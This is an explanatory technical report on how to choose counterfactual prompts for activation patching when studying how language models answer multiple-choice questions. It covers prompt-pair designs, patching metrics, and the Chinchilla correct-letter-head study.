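# Choosing counterfactual inputs for activation patching in multiple-choice question answering

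## Multiple-choice prompts and how activation patching works

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model cause it to give a particular answer. A researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies some of the internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. The method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The results depend heavily on the second prompt, which for a multiple-choice question can be made by reordering, relabeling or rewording the options, changing the question, or adding random noise.

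Much of what people believe about the abilities of language models is based on multiple-choice tests. MMLU, a widely used benchmark with exam-style questions in 57 subjects, scores a model on the one letter it outputs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) points out that a wrong letter may mean that the model misunderstood the question, the multiple-choice format, or both, so the letter alone is limited evidence of ability. Activation patching can be used to examine the steps between the question and the letter, provided the two prompts differ in the right respect.

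### The colour-copying task

The running example comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. The prompt begins "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?", then lists four options (A gray, B black, C white, D pink) and ends with "Answer:". The correct output is D.

The question deliberately contains its own answer. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) designed the task in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* so that a model needs almost no ability beyond handling the multiple-choice format. Without options, all of their models scored 100% when answering the same kind of question with the colour word. If a model then fails when given options, the format is the cause. Mueller and colleagues enlarged the set to 260 questions. On their test questions, two small open models, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, scored 100%, and Llama-3.1 8B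 scored 92%. The much older GPT-2 Small scored 6%, which is worse than guessing among the four letters. This is possible because its answers weren't restricted to those letters.

Salmon meat really is pink, so a model given the salmon prompt could recall the colour from training instead of reading it in the sentence. Wong and colleagues therefore replace the object's name with "this object". They also worry that a signal that seems to mark the correct option may only mark a word that already appeared in the question.

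For the correct option in this prompt, the option text is "pink", the option position is fourth, and the option letter is D. The model has to choose the right text, find its position in the list, and output the letter that labels it there. Linking the chosen text to its letter is called symbol binding, a term from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022). The link holds only for one prompt, because nothing a model learned in training ties "pink" to D.

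Models can do this step badly even when they do the rest well. Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it chose A. When they reversed the list, it still chose A, which was now French beans. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, GPT-3 got 41.4% right when it had to output a letter, but 57.4% when the researchers scored the wording of each option separately and took the most likely one. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on computer code, did better with letters (83.0%) than without (65.6%). A study that looked only at GPT-3's letters would therefore have underestimated its knowledge of science.

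### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers.

Each token has a running vector that travels up through the layers, and researchers call it the *residual stream*. A layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule for one layer is:

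state after the layer = state before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

*Attention heads* move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one, then brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in every layer, or 1,024 in total. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single token without access to the vectors at other tokens. In multiple choice, the model predicts its letter at the final token, here the colon after "Answer". The facts that decide the letter are earlier in the prompt, so only attention heads can bring them to the colon.

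After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into *logits*, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

Attention heads cannot attend to later tokens, so the state at "gray" in the salmon prompt is the same whatever comes after it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) applies this to prompts that put a reading passage after the options. In these prompts, the states at the option tokens cannot contain information about the passage, so the model has to match the passage to the options at a later token.

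### Patching, step by step

Patching needs a counterfactual prompt, that is, an altered version of the original. Mueller and colleagues supply one for the salmon question that exchanges the last two option texts:

| Option position | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | A gray | A gray |
| Second | B black | B black |
| Third | C white | C pink |
| Fourth | D pink | D white |
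| Correct letter | D | C |

Researchers often call the original prompt "clean" and the counterfactual "corrupted", although nothing is wrong with the counterfactual in this pair. The source prompt supplies activations that alter the model's run on the receiving prompt. The steps below use the original prompt as the source.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its internal activations. It answers D.
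2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the logits. It answers C.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again. At one chosen layer and token, overwrite one activation with the stored value from step 1, and let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. Compare the logits for D and C with those from step 2.
5. Repeat for other layers, tokens and components.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also require that the model answer both prompts correctly and that the two correct answers differ. If the answers were the same, patching could not shift the model's output from one to the other.

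The patched activation can be the residual stream at a token, which contains everything that earlier layers have written there, or something smaller, such as the output of one head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with the residual stream and then narrowing down.

Some results of such a sweep are certain in advance. Replacing the residual stream at the final token after the last layer always switches the answer to D, because the model computes its logits from that vector. Replacing activations before the third option's text has no effect, because the two prompts, and therefore their activations, are identical up to that point. The informative result is the layer and token between these extremes where the effect appears.

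Nanda's *Attribution Patching* works through an example with GPT-2 Small. The original prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", for which the correct answer is "Mary", and the counterfactual changes the second "John" to "Mary". In the early layers, only a patch at the changed name restores the original answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token without passing through any other token. Nanda cautions that the experiment tracks where the information about the repeated name travels but leaves open what the model computes with it. The same caution applies to the salmon example. A patch that turns C into D has moved something that decides the letter, which could be a colour, a place in the list or the letter itself.

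### Restoring and disrupting

Patching can run in either direction. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are *sufficient* to restore the clean answer. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean ones were *necessary*. The two tests can disagree, and Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why.

Suppose a late component produces the answer only if two earlier components both carry the right signal. Restoring one of the two in a corrupted run does not bring the answer back, because the other still carries the wrong signal, but disrupting either one in a clean run breaks the answer. If one right signal is enough, restoring either component brings the answer back, and disrupting just one has no effect because the other still carries the right signal.

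Real models contain both arrangements. Some have backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss. A disrupting patch would then show only about 30% of the damaged head's normal contribution.

Restoring patches can also mislead. A late component in the clean run has already received the results of all the clean processing before it, so restoring that component alone can bring back the whole answer. A head that only passes on an answer will therefore look as important as one that helped determine it. This is the more serious error for anyone who wants to find where a model computes that salmon is pink.

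In the salmon pair, copying an activation from the original prompt into the counterfactual both restores D and disrupts C. If two heads contribute to the answer and the researcher patches only one, that head raises D while the other still raises C, so the result should fall somewhere in the middle. Patching in the opposite direction, from the counterfactual into the original, is still a separate experiment and can give a different number.

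### Measuring the change

A patch seldom flips the answer outright, so researchers measure how far it moves the output. The logit difference here is the logit of D minus the logit of C. The probability of D is the softmax value. To compare patches across prompts, one rescales the chosen measure into a normalised recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Values can fall outside this range, for instance when a patch makes the corrupted answer stronger.

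The logits below are invented. They assume that only the four letters compete.

| Run | A | B | C | D | Logit difference (D − C) | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt (clean) | 10 | 10 | 11 | 16 | +5 | 98.8% |
| Counterfactual prompt (corrupted) | 10 | 10 | 16 | 11 | −5 | 0.7% |
| Patch head X | 10 | 10 | 13 | 14 | +1 | 71.2% |
| Patch head Y | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 | +2 | 53.4% |
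| Patch that levels all four letters | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 25.0% |

For head X the recovery in logit difference is (1 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)), or 0.60. The same formula gives these values for the three patches:

| Patch | Recovery by logit difference | Recovery by probability of D | Recovery by logit of D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head X | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Head Y | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Levelling | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

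Head Y ranks first by logit difference, and head X ranks first by probability. Patching head Y lowers C's logit without raising D's, which closes the gap between the two letters but leaves A and B close behind D. The last column follows Wong and colleagues, who put only the clean answer's logit into the formula, and by that measure head Y has no effect. The levelling patch removes the model's preference entirely but still produces half of the possible recovery in logit difference. Because logit difference can mislead in this way, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the individual logits too, even though it is the metric they trust most.

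They favor logit difference because each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, which translates roughly into adding to the logits. Probability doesn't change linearly with the logits. They say a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit difference also cancels out any component that raises the logits of C and D equally, perhaps because it promotes letters in general. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends logit difference for the same reason.

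Probability and logit difference also disagree in real models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on prompts about facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Patching at the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of patching at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. In GPT-2 Small, they looked for a head that earlier work had found to lower the logit of the correct name. They detected it with logit difference but not with probability, because the corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that.

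Probability is still useful in multiple choice because it shows whether a letter has become more likely than the rest of the vocabulary, which the difference between two letters' logits cannot show. Wiegreffe and colleagues report it alongside the logits for this reason.

### What the second prompt leaves out

No metric can make up for a badly chosen pair of prompts. Zhang and Nanda note that if changing the prompt does not affect a head, patching will miss it whichever metric is used. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of one prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and another about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses those that register that the answer is a country, because those components behave the same way in both runs. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

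In the salmon pair, pink is the right colour in both prompts. A head that carries "pink" to the final token may have nearly the same activation in each, so patching it would change little, even if the model could not answer without it. A component can show an effect only if its activation differs between the two prompts in a way that changes the metric. For each way of altering a multiple-choice prompt, we therefore need to know which activations it changes and whether they encode the answer or only its letter.

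## What each change to the prompt varies and what it can reveal

To predict which activations will differ between two prompts, a researcher needs some account of what the model computes on the way to its letter. The simplest account is a chain:

question → correct text → its position → its letter

In the salmon prompt, the question determines the answer text ("pink"), that text is fourth in the list, and the fourth letter is D. This chain of steps is only a hypothesis, since a real model may skip a step or do two together, but it gives definite predictions about what a patch should do.

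Suppose a researcher patches one site, meaning one layer and token or the output of one head. Suppose also that in the source run this site holds one link of the chain and nothing else. The model carries on from the patched value using the options of the receiving prompt, so the output depends on what the site holds:

- If it holds the correct text, the model outputs the letter that labels this text in the receiving prompt.
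- If it holds the position, the model outputs whatever letter stands at that place in the receiving prompt.
- If it holds the letter, the model outputs the source prompt's letter, even if the receiving prompt has no such letter.

These rules apply to sites where the model stores its chosen answer, such as the final token in later layers. In early layers, an option's token mostly encodes that option's wording, whether or not the option is correct. Suppose "pink" is the third option in the source prompt but appears in a different position in the original. Copying the early state of "pink" into the original's third option gives the model a list that contains "pink" twice. This may well change the output, but only because the patch has edited the list.

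### The alterations and what they change

Mueller and colleagues supply nine altered versions of each colour question, four of which appear in the table below. The versions that move a letter together with its text, and those that ask a new question about the same options, were written for this report in the same style.

| Alteration | Altered prompt | Correct text | Position | Letter | What changes |
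|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Salmon meat is pink: A gray, B black, C white, D pink | pink | fourth | D | – |
| Reordering | Salmon meat is pink: A gray, B black, C pink, D white | pink | third | C | position and letter |
| Relabelling | Salmon meat is pink: E gray, Z black, F white, L pink | pink | fourth | L | letter |
| Letter and text moved together | Salmon meat is pink: A gray, B black, D pink, C white | pink | third | D | position |
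| Text replacement in place | Salmon meat is yellow: A gray, B black, C white, D yellow | yellow | fourth | D | text |
| New question, same options | Salmon meat is white: A gray, B black, C white, D pink | white | third | C | all three |
| New noun | A banana is pink: A gray, B black, C white, D pink | pink | fourth | D | none |

Reordering the answer texts changes a moved text's letter as well as its position, because the letters stay in place. Changing only the position requires moving the letter with the text, which leaves the letters out of alphabetical order.

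### What each pair hides

In the next table, the original prompt is the receiving prompt and an altered prompt is the source. The table gives the letter the model should output after the patch. The original answer is D, so a D means the patch has no visible effect.

| Source prompt | Site holds the text | Site holds the position | Site holds the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | D | C | C |
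| Relabelling | D | D | L |
| Letter and text moved together | D | C | D |
| Text replacement with "yellow" | no match | D | D |
| "White" and "pink" exchanged throughout | C | D | D |
| New question, same options | C | C | C |

The pair of prompts in the previous section differs in the order of the choices. Reordering can't reveal a site that holds "pink". It also can't distinguish a site that holds a position from one that holds a letter, because patching either one changes the answer to C.

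Reordering the options doesn't reveal sites that hold "pink", so it is easy to misread a sweep over layers as showing when the model selects the answer. Suppose that patching the final token has no effect up to layer 17 and switches the answer at layer 18. This shows that a position or letter arrives at the final token around layer 18. The model may have selected the text long before, and the final token could have held "pink" since layer 10 without affecting the results.

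Relabelling the options shows an effect only where the site holds the letter, so a positive result is clear. A null result could mean that the site holds the text, the position or nothing relevant. Moving the letter and text together isolates the position in the same way.

If text replacement changes the source answer to "yellow", patching a site that holds the text gives the model a colour that is not among the receiving prompt's options. The patch may well disturb the answer, but we can't predict a particular letter. Exchanging "white" and "pink" throughout the prompt solves this. The source then begins "Salmon meat is white" and lists A gray, B black, C pink, D white. The correct answer is still fourth and still D, but its text is now "white", which the receiving prompt labels C, so patching a site that holds the text should change the model's answer to C.

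Changing the question while keeping the options fixed is the least discriminating of these changes. The correct answer's text, position and letter all correspond to C, so every site that holds any of them shows an effect, and you can't tell from the output which one a site holds. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a pair of this kind, in which the model completes either "Rome is the capital of" or "Paris is the capital of" from an identical list of countries. The list has no letters, but the correct country and its position still change together. This design changes very little of the prompt, only one word in the salmon version, so it is good for tracing when information from the question reaches the final token, but not for finding out what form that information takes.

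Changing the noun should have no effect at any site that holds a link of the chain, so it is a useful control. If patching from "A banana is pink" often breaks the answer, the patch itself is doing damage, and probably does a similar amount in the other pairs.

### A pair that separates all three

One patch can distinguish the answer's text, position and letter if the source prompt is suitable. The prompt pair below is a constructed example with no published results.

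| Option position | Receiving prompt: "Salmon meat is pink" | Source prompt: "Salmon meat is white" |
|---|---|---|
| First | A gray | E white |
| Second | B black | Z gray |
| Third | C white | F black |
| Fourth | D pink | L pink |
| Correct letter | D | E |

In the source prompt the correct text is "white", its position is first and its letter is E. A researcher copies one activation from this run into the receiving run and reads the output:

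- **C** if the site holds the text, because the receiving prompt labels "white" with C.
- **A** if it holds the position, because A is the first letter there.
- **E** if it holds the letter.
- **D** if it holds none of them.

No link of the chain predicts B. If B turns up often, the patch is probably disrupting the model and not transferring an answer.

Repeating the patch at the final token, layer by layer, would also test the order of the chain. If the model brings each link to that token in turn, the output should change from D to C, then A, then E. The final E is certain, as with any patch after the last layer. If C never appeared, that would suggest that the model chooses the text at some other token, perhaps among the options, and that only a position or letter reaches the final token.

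The closest published experiment used lists of people and things, without answer options. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how a model retrieves one item of a pair when given the other. In their original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the counterfactual, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the whole residual stream at the final token from the counterfactual run into the original run.

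Each explanation again predicts a different word. If the patch carries the position of the pair (second), the model should output "jam". If it carries the name in the question, the model should look up Ann in the original list and output "ale". If it carries a direct pointer to the answer word, the model should output "pie". If it carries none of these, the answer remains "tea".

No single explanation accounted for the results from nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 pairs, position determined the output almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the outputs, and the name or the answer word determined some of the others. Many of the remaining errors were items close to the indicated position, as if the model had only approximate information about position.

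### How the three-way pair can mislead

A multiple-choice model could mix signals in the same way. If the final token holds both "white" and "first", the patch raises the logits of both C and A, and which one ranks higher may depend on a small difference in strength. Counting only the top answer would then assign the site to one link when it holds two. Recording the logits of all the predicted letters is safer.

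Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that scores each item by adding a bell-shaped term centred on the indicated position and a separate bonus for the item favoured by each of the other two mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2 2B scored about 0.95 against the model's actual output probabilities. A version that put all the probability on the indicated position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all items as equally likely. The other two mechanisms may matter less in multiple choice, because four options is a much shorter list than 20 pairs, and earlier work found that position explains the behaviour well with two or three pairs.

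A result that suggests a position pointer can also come from a simpler mechanism. Suppose the model marks the correct option at its option-end token, the newline after the option, and the final token later attends to the marked option. In the source run, the mark is on the first option. Copying that token's state into the receiving run leaves both the first and fourth options marked, and the model may answer A. This looks like evidence of a position pointer, but the patched state encodes only "this option is correct", not the option's position. Copying the state from the end of the fourth option instead would remove the mark from "pink" without adding one elsewhere, so this mechanism would not predict the result. Patching all four option ends at once moves the mark properly, but also copies information about the source's option texts and letters.

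The final token avoids that confusion, since it belongs to no option. But its residual stream is a single vector that contains everything the model has written there, and some of this may not fit the receiving prompt. For example, if the final token holds a pointer to the letter E, and a later head has to retrieve the letter from the list, the retrieval will fail because the receiving prompt's list has no E.

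Gur-Arieh and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with the output "pie", which could have come from a pointer to the word or from the word itself. They made a second counterfactual in which Ann loves cod, a word missing from the original prompt. The model did not output "cod" when they patched at the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier layer therefore held a pointer whose target was missing from the original prompt, and the later layer held the answer itself. The later result also shows that the model can output a word that is not in its prompt, so an inability to do so cannot explain the earlier result.

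The salmon pair allows a similar comparison if a second source prompt uses the familiar letters in scrambled order: B white, A gray, D black, C pink. The text still predicts C and the position still predicts A, but the letter now predicts B, which the receiving prompt does contain. If a site produces B with this source but not E with the other, it probably holds a pointer to a letter. If it produces both, it holds the letter itself. The drawback of the scrambled version is that it uses all four letters, leaving none to reveal damage.

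### Pairs with the same correct letter

Two of the alterations that isolate a single link, moving letter and text together and exchanging the two colours throughout, leave D as the correct letter in both prompts. The usual measure, the logit difference between the two prompts' correct letters, does not work on these pairs because it subtracts the logit of D from itself. The difference is zero in every run, whatever the patch does, so the normalised recovery is 0 divided by 0.

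The pairs are still usable because a patch can produce an answer that is wrong in both prompts. When the source prompt moves D and "pink" up to third place, patching a site that holds "third" will make the model output C on the receiving prompt, although C is the answer to neither prompt. The measure to use is the raw change, from before to after the patch, in the logit of C minus the logit of D, because there is no run in which C is correct and so no natural reference for rescaling.

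Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used this design on small transformers trained from scratch. In their notation, the input lists two name-attribute pairs and then repeats one name, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice", and the model should answer "friendly". The other prompt swaps the order of the pairs, giving "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice", which does not change the answer.

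The patch copies the output of an attention head at the last word from the first prompt into the second. If the head carries the fact that Alice's pair comes first, the model will answer from the first pair of the second prompt and say "tall". That answer is wrong for both prompts, and only the hypothesis about pair order predicts it. Li and Webb scored each head by how far patching it moved the logits from "friendly" towards "tall". Among individual heads, the effect was concentrated in two heads of the first layer.

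They then used a more conventional pair that exchanged the attributes in place, "Alice tall Bob friendly Alice", so the correct answer did change. This time the heads that had an effect were spread over several later layers. A study that used only the second pair would have found heads that carry the attribute and could have missed the two that carry the order.

The experiment uses made-up tokens and small models, so it does not show how a large model answers multiple-choice questions. Its design does transfer directly, with each letter and its text in place of a name and its attribute. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits (sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour), follows the common practice of using answer-changing alterations to find a circuit and reserving answer-preserving ones for checking that it survives superficial changes. That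 is sensible when the only available measure is the difference between two correct answers. When there is a third answer to score, as in this experiment, researchers can also use an answer-preserving pair to find components.

### What makes a pair usable

The model has to answer both prompts correctly. If it gets the source prompt wrong, the patch copies the state behind a wrong answer, and the predictions above no longer apply. This is easy to overlook because the altered prompts look just as easy as the original. Mueller and colleagues measured accuracy on each alteration, on a test set of 50 questions:

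| Version of the prompt | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Letters E, Z, F, L as labels | 90% | 70% | 52% |
| New noun | 70% | 92% | 100% |
| New colour | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| New noun and new colour | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen loses almost half its correct answers when the options are labeled with unfamiliar letters. A researcher can discard the questions it gets wrong, but the model may answer the remaining ones by some unusual method. Number labels avoid the drop in accuracy, but "3" is both the label of the third option and a name for its position, so a site that holds "third" may be hard to tell apart from one that holds "3".

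Llama does badly on different versions of the prompt, those in which only the noun or only the colour changes, and recovers when both change. In the published example, the single changes give "A banana is pink" and "Salmon meat is yellow", while the double change gives "A banana is yellow", which is true. Facts about bananas and salmon that Llama learned in training may be affecting its answers, although 50 questions is a small sample and the two smaller models show little or no such pattern. Both problems could affect the three-way pair, because its source prompt uses the letters E, Z, F and L and claims that salmon is white. Replacing the noun with "this object" would remove the false claim.

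Token positions also have to line up. A patch copies the state at one token into the matching token of the other run, and a colour or noun that the model splits into two tokens shifts every later token. The state from the end of the third option could then be copied into the middle of the fourth. In the colour task, a researcher can choose words with the same number of tokens, but this is harder with exam questions. One question in ARC, a set of school science questions, asks how a tiger gets its stripes, and the options are phrases such as "from its environment" and "from its parents". Reordering phrases of different lengths moves the boundaries between the options. Mueller and colleagues left out the noun and colour changes for ARC because its questions follow no shared token-by-token template.

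When the two prompts differ in length, researchers can still match tokens by role, such as the newline after the second option or the final colon. This works well for the final token but less well inside the options, where the third word of a three-word phrase has no obvious counterpart in a two-word phrase. CircuitKIT includes checks on tokenisation, length and whether the prompts have diverged in meaning, so users can reject bad pairs before using computing time on them.

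The predicted outputs must differ from each other and from the original answer. The receiving prompt therefore needs at least three options, one each for the text prediction, the position prediction and "no effect". Varying which letter goes with which prediction also helps. In the pair above, the position prediction is always A, so a model that defaults to A whenever a patch disrupts it, much as GPT-3 kept answering A when the food options changed places, would appear to store positions. With four options, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to assign the original answer, the text prediction and the position prediction to different places in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise let the places indicated by their three mechanisms vary freely over the whole list.

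### Whether the counterfactual defines the task

If each pair can detect only what it changes, choosing the pair partly determines the result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) make a more general version of this argument in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They examined tests of whether a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. One well-known circuit, for sentences like the one about John and Mary, had scored 87% in the original study. Reasonable changes to the test, such as replacing connections between components instead of whole components, produced some scores above 100% and others below zero.

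Their clearest case is a tiny transformer built from a known program, so how it works is known. At each character, it outputs the share of characters so far that are x. One connection carries only each character's position. When Miller and colleagues replaced this signal with the one from a different text, nothing changed, because the third character is third in any text. By this test, the connection is not part of the circuit. When they replaced the signal with zeros instead, the model lost the position information, so by that test the connection is essential.

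Both tests are correct, but working out the position is part of the task in only one of them. Earlier researchers had graded three circuit-finding algorithms against the answer obtained by replacing signals with zeros. The algorithms instead swapped in signals from other texts, so they seemed to make mistakes. All three were perfect when graded against the answer that swapping gives.

Patching between the salmon prompts likewise cannot find the information that makes the model reply with a label rather than the colour, because every version in the table offers four labelled options and ends with "Answer:". Replacing activations with zeros can remove this shared information, though it may put the model in a state that no real prompt produces. Replacing them with their averages over these prompts would not remove it, because the averages keep whatever is the same in all of them.

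Miller and colleagues say that the ablation "partly determines the task". By ablation they mean the whole procedure, including which components to replace, at which tokens and in which direction, so two researchers with identical prompts could still be testing different things. Later papers make a stronger claim about the counterfactual. Mueller and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' argument for their view that the counterfactual largely defines the task, and Wong and colleagues write that it "essentially" does.

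A pair of prompts made by reordering the options can't show where the model holds the text "pink", but a researcher can get around this limit by comparing several kinds of pair. A site that holds the correct answer's position should respond when the answer's letter and text move together, but not when the options are relabelled. A site that holds the letter should do the reverse, and a site that holds the text should respond only when the correct text changes. Wong and colleagues use two kinds of counterfactual, one that changes the correct letter and one that changes the correct content. Mueller and colleagues combine reordering with new letters, which separates position from letter in one prompt.

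Each separate pair makes a smaller change than the three-way pair, so any one patch is less likely to go wrong. The three-way pair shows which signal has the strongest effect when text, position and letter disagree in the same run. If the two approaches lead to different conclusions about a site, the likely causes are a mixture of signals or damage from the larger change.

Different lists of components from two prompt pairs do not prove that the model works differently on them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches with the same kind of tokens. Connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but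 the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance. The method did detect a real difference in small transformers trained to copy from the prompt on one cue and answer from memory on another, where the two behaviours used different parts.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports something similar for a model of protein sequences. It used several kinds of counterfactual to search for the circuit that recognises repeated segments, and found that the choice affected the circuit's size more than its underlying mechanism. The choice of counterfactual still matters for multiple-choice questions, because reordering and relabelling change different links of the chain, whereas the protein counterfactuals all tested for the repeat.

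In multiple choice, if reordering the options and relabelling them identify different sets of heads, each set has to be patched again with the other prompt pair before concluding that there are two mechanisms. If the "position" heads also switch the answer under relabelling, they carry the letter as well, and the difference between the two sets may come from the search.

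## Heads that output the correct letter: the Chinchilla study of 2023

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how a language model answers multiple-choice questions. To find the components involved, the team patched between unrelated exam questions rather than reordering or relabelling the options. They worked at Google DeepMind and studied its closed model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Earlier circuits had been found in much smaller models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the team wanted to see whether the same methods would work on a model about 600 times larger.

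They asked how Chinchilla gets from the correct option text to the correct letter, and left the question of how it knows which text is correct to future work. Only the largest Chinchilla model could do the part they were interested in. The table gives accuracy on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, where guessing would score 25%:

| Size of model | Scored by letter | Scored by option text |
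|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model apparently encodes some of the answers but can't convert them into letters. To check this, the team wrote questions that need no factual knowledge, only matching a word fragment such as "concent" to one of the options. The two smaller models still did no better than chance. Their average loss (the negative log probability of the correct letter) equaled that of a model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 25%, so they had learned to answer with one of the letters but not to choose the correct one.

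### The prompts and the patch

The prompts came from six MMLU subjects in which Chinchilla does well. In one prompt, the question is when, according to Marx, religion would disappear, and the correct option is C, "a socialist revolution removed the need for capitalist ideology". Every prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the final token is an opening bracket and the model only has to add the letter. Without the bracket, it would split its probability among nearly identical tokens, such as the letter with and without a space in front.

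The first step was not patching. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can calculate directly how much that output contributes to each letter's logit:

direct effect = W × (component's output) / RMS

W is the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. Before the conversion, the model divides the vector by RMS, its root mean square. Lieberum and colleagues then subtracted the average effect on A, B, C and D from the effect on the correct letter. A head that adds 3 to the correct letter and 1 to each of the others has an average effect of 1.5, so its net effect on the correct letter is also 1.5. A head that adds 2 to all four letters has a net effect of zero. Like logit difference, the measure leaves out components that promote letters in general, and the team found several of these while exploring.

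The researchers averaged the net effect over 128 prompts. Forty-five components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so this is less than 1% of its heads and MLPs. They call these 45 components the output nodes. The total excludes some other components that consistently pushed against the correct letter.

The team then tested the set by patching. They drew two questions independently from the same subjects, with different correct letters, and copied the chosen components' outputs at the final token from the source question's run into the receiving question's run. For single components, they measured the change in the logit of the source's correct letter, again relative to the average of the four letters. For all 45 together, they measured the loss on that letter over the whole vocabulary and the accuracy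 when choosing among the four letters, with 128 prompts for each correct letter. The joint patch recovered most of the loss and accuracy that the model achieves when it runs normally on the source prompt.

Suppose the source is the Marx question and the receiving prompt is an unrelated question whose answer is A. If the patch makes the model answer C, it must have transferred the third position or the letter C, because no option in the new list matches the text about a socialist revolution. As with reordering, this pair of prompts can't be used to distinguish position from letter. Unlike reordering, it also changes the subject, the question and all the options, so a patch may bring in a lot of irrelevant material. The advantage is that a positive result shows that the signal in the output nodes does not depend on the subject.

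It is not very surprising that the joint patch worked, because the team chose these components because they write the correct letter into the logits. The test was still worth doing, since later layers could have cancelled the effect, but it provides little evidence about how the model arrived at the letter.

Patching single components gave messier results. The two components with the largest direct effects had considerably smaller effects when patched. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this, but later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, or mixing activations from two different prompts may have side effects. The researchers also could not explain why almost all the components had a negative effect on prompts where B was correct. They considered using these results to remove false positives from the list of 45, but decided against it because the effects varied so much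 from prompt to prompt.

### How a correct letter head works

The team sorted the 32 heads by where they attend from the final token. Some attend mostly to the same letter whatever the answer is, and some spread their attention evenly over all four letters. Others, late in the network, attend to the last few tokens and may amplify an existing signal. The heads of most interest, which the researchers call *correct letter heads*, attend to whichever letter is correct. The boundaries between the groups are not sharp.

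A head decides where to attend by comparing vectors. It computes a *query* at the current token and a *key* at every token it can attend to, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. It then collects a *value* vector from those tokens. When C is the correct answer, a correct letter head works roughly as follows:

1. At the final token, it computes a query from what earlier layers have written there.
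2. The query matches the key at the letter C in the list better than the keys at A, B and D, so the head attends mostly to C.
3. The value at C encodes which letter it is, and the head copies this to the final token.
4. The copied vector raises the logit of C.

The head with the largest direct effect of all, head 62 in layer 40, works this way.

The order of the tokens shows that the model has largely chosen its answer before this point. Each letter comes before its option text, so the state at the letter C contains nothing about a socialist revolution, and the head can't use that state to evaluate the option. The state at the final token must already contain information about which letter to attend to.

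One loophole is that the letter C comes after the first two options, so it could contain information about whether either of them was correct. A head could use this to find the answer by elimination, and Lieberum and colleagues suspect that one of the heads outside the correct letter group does something similar.

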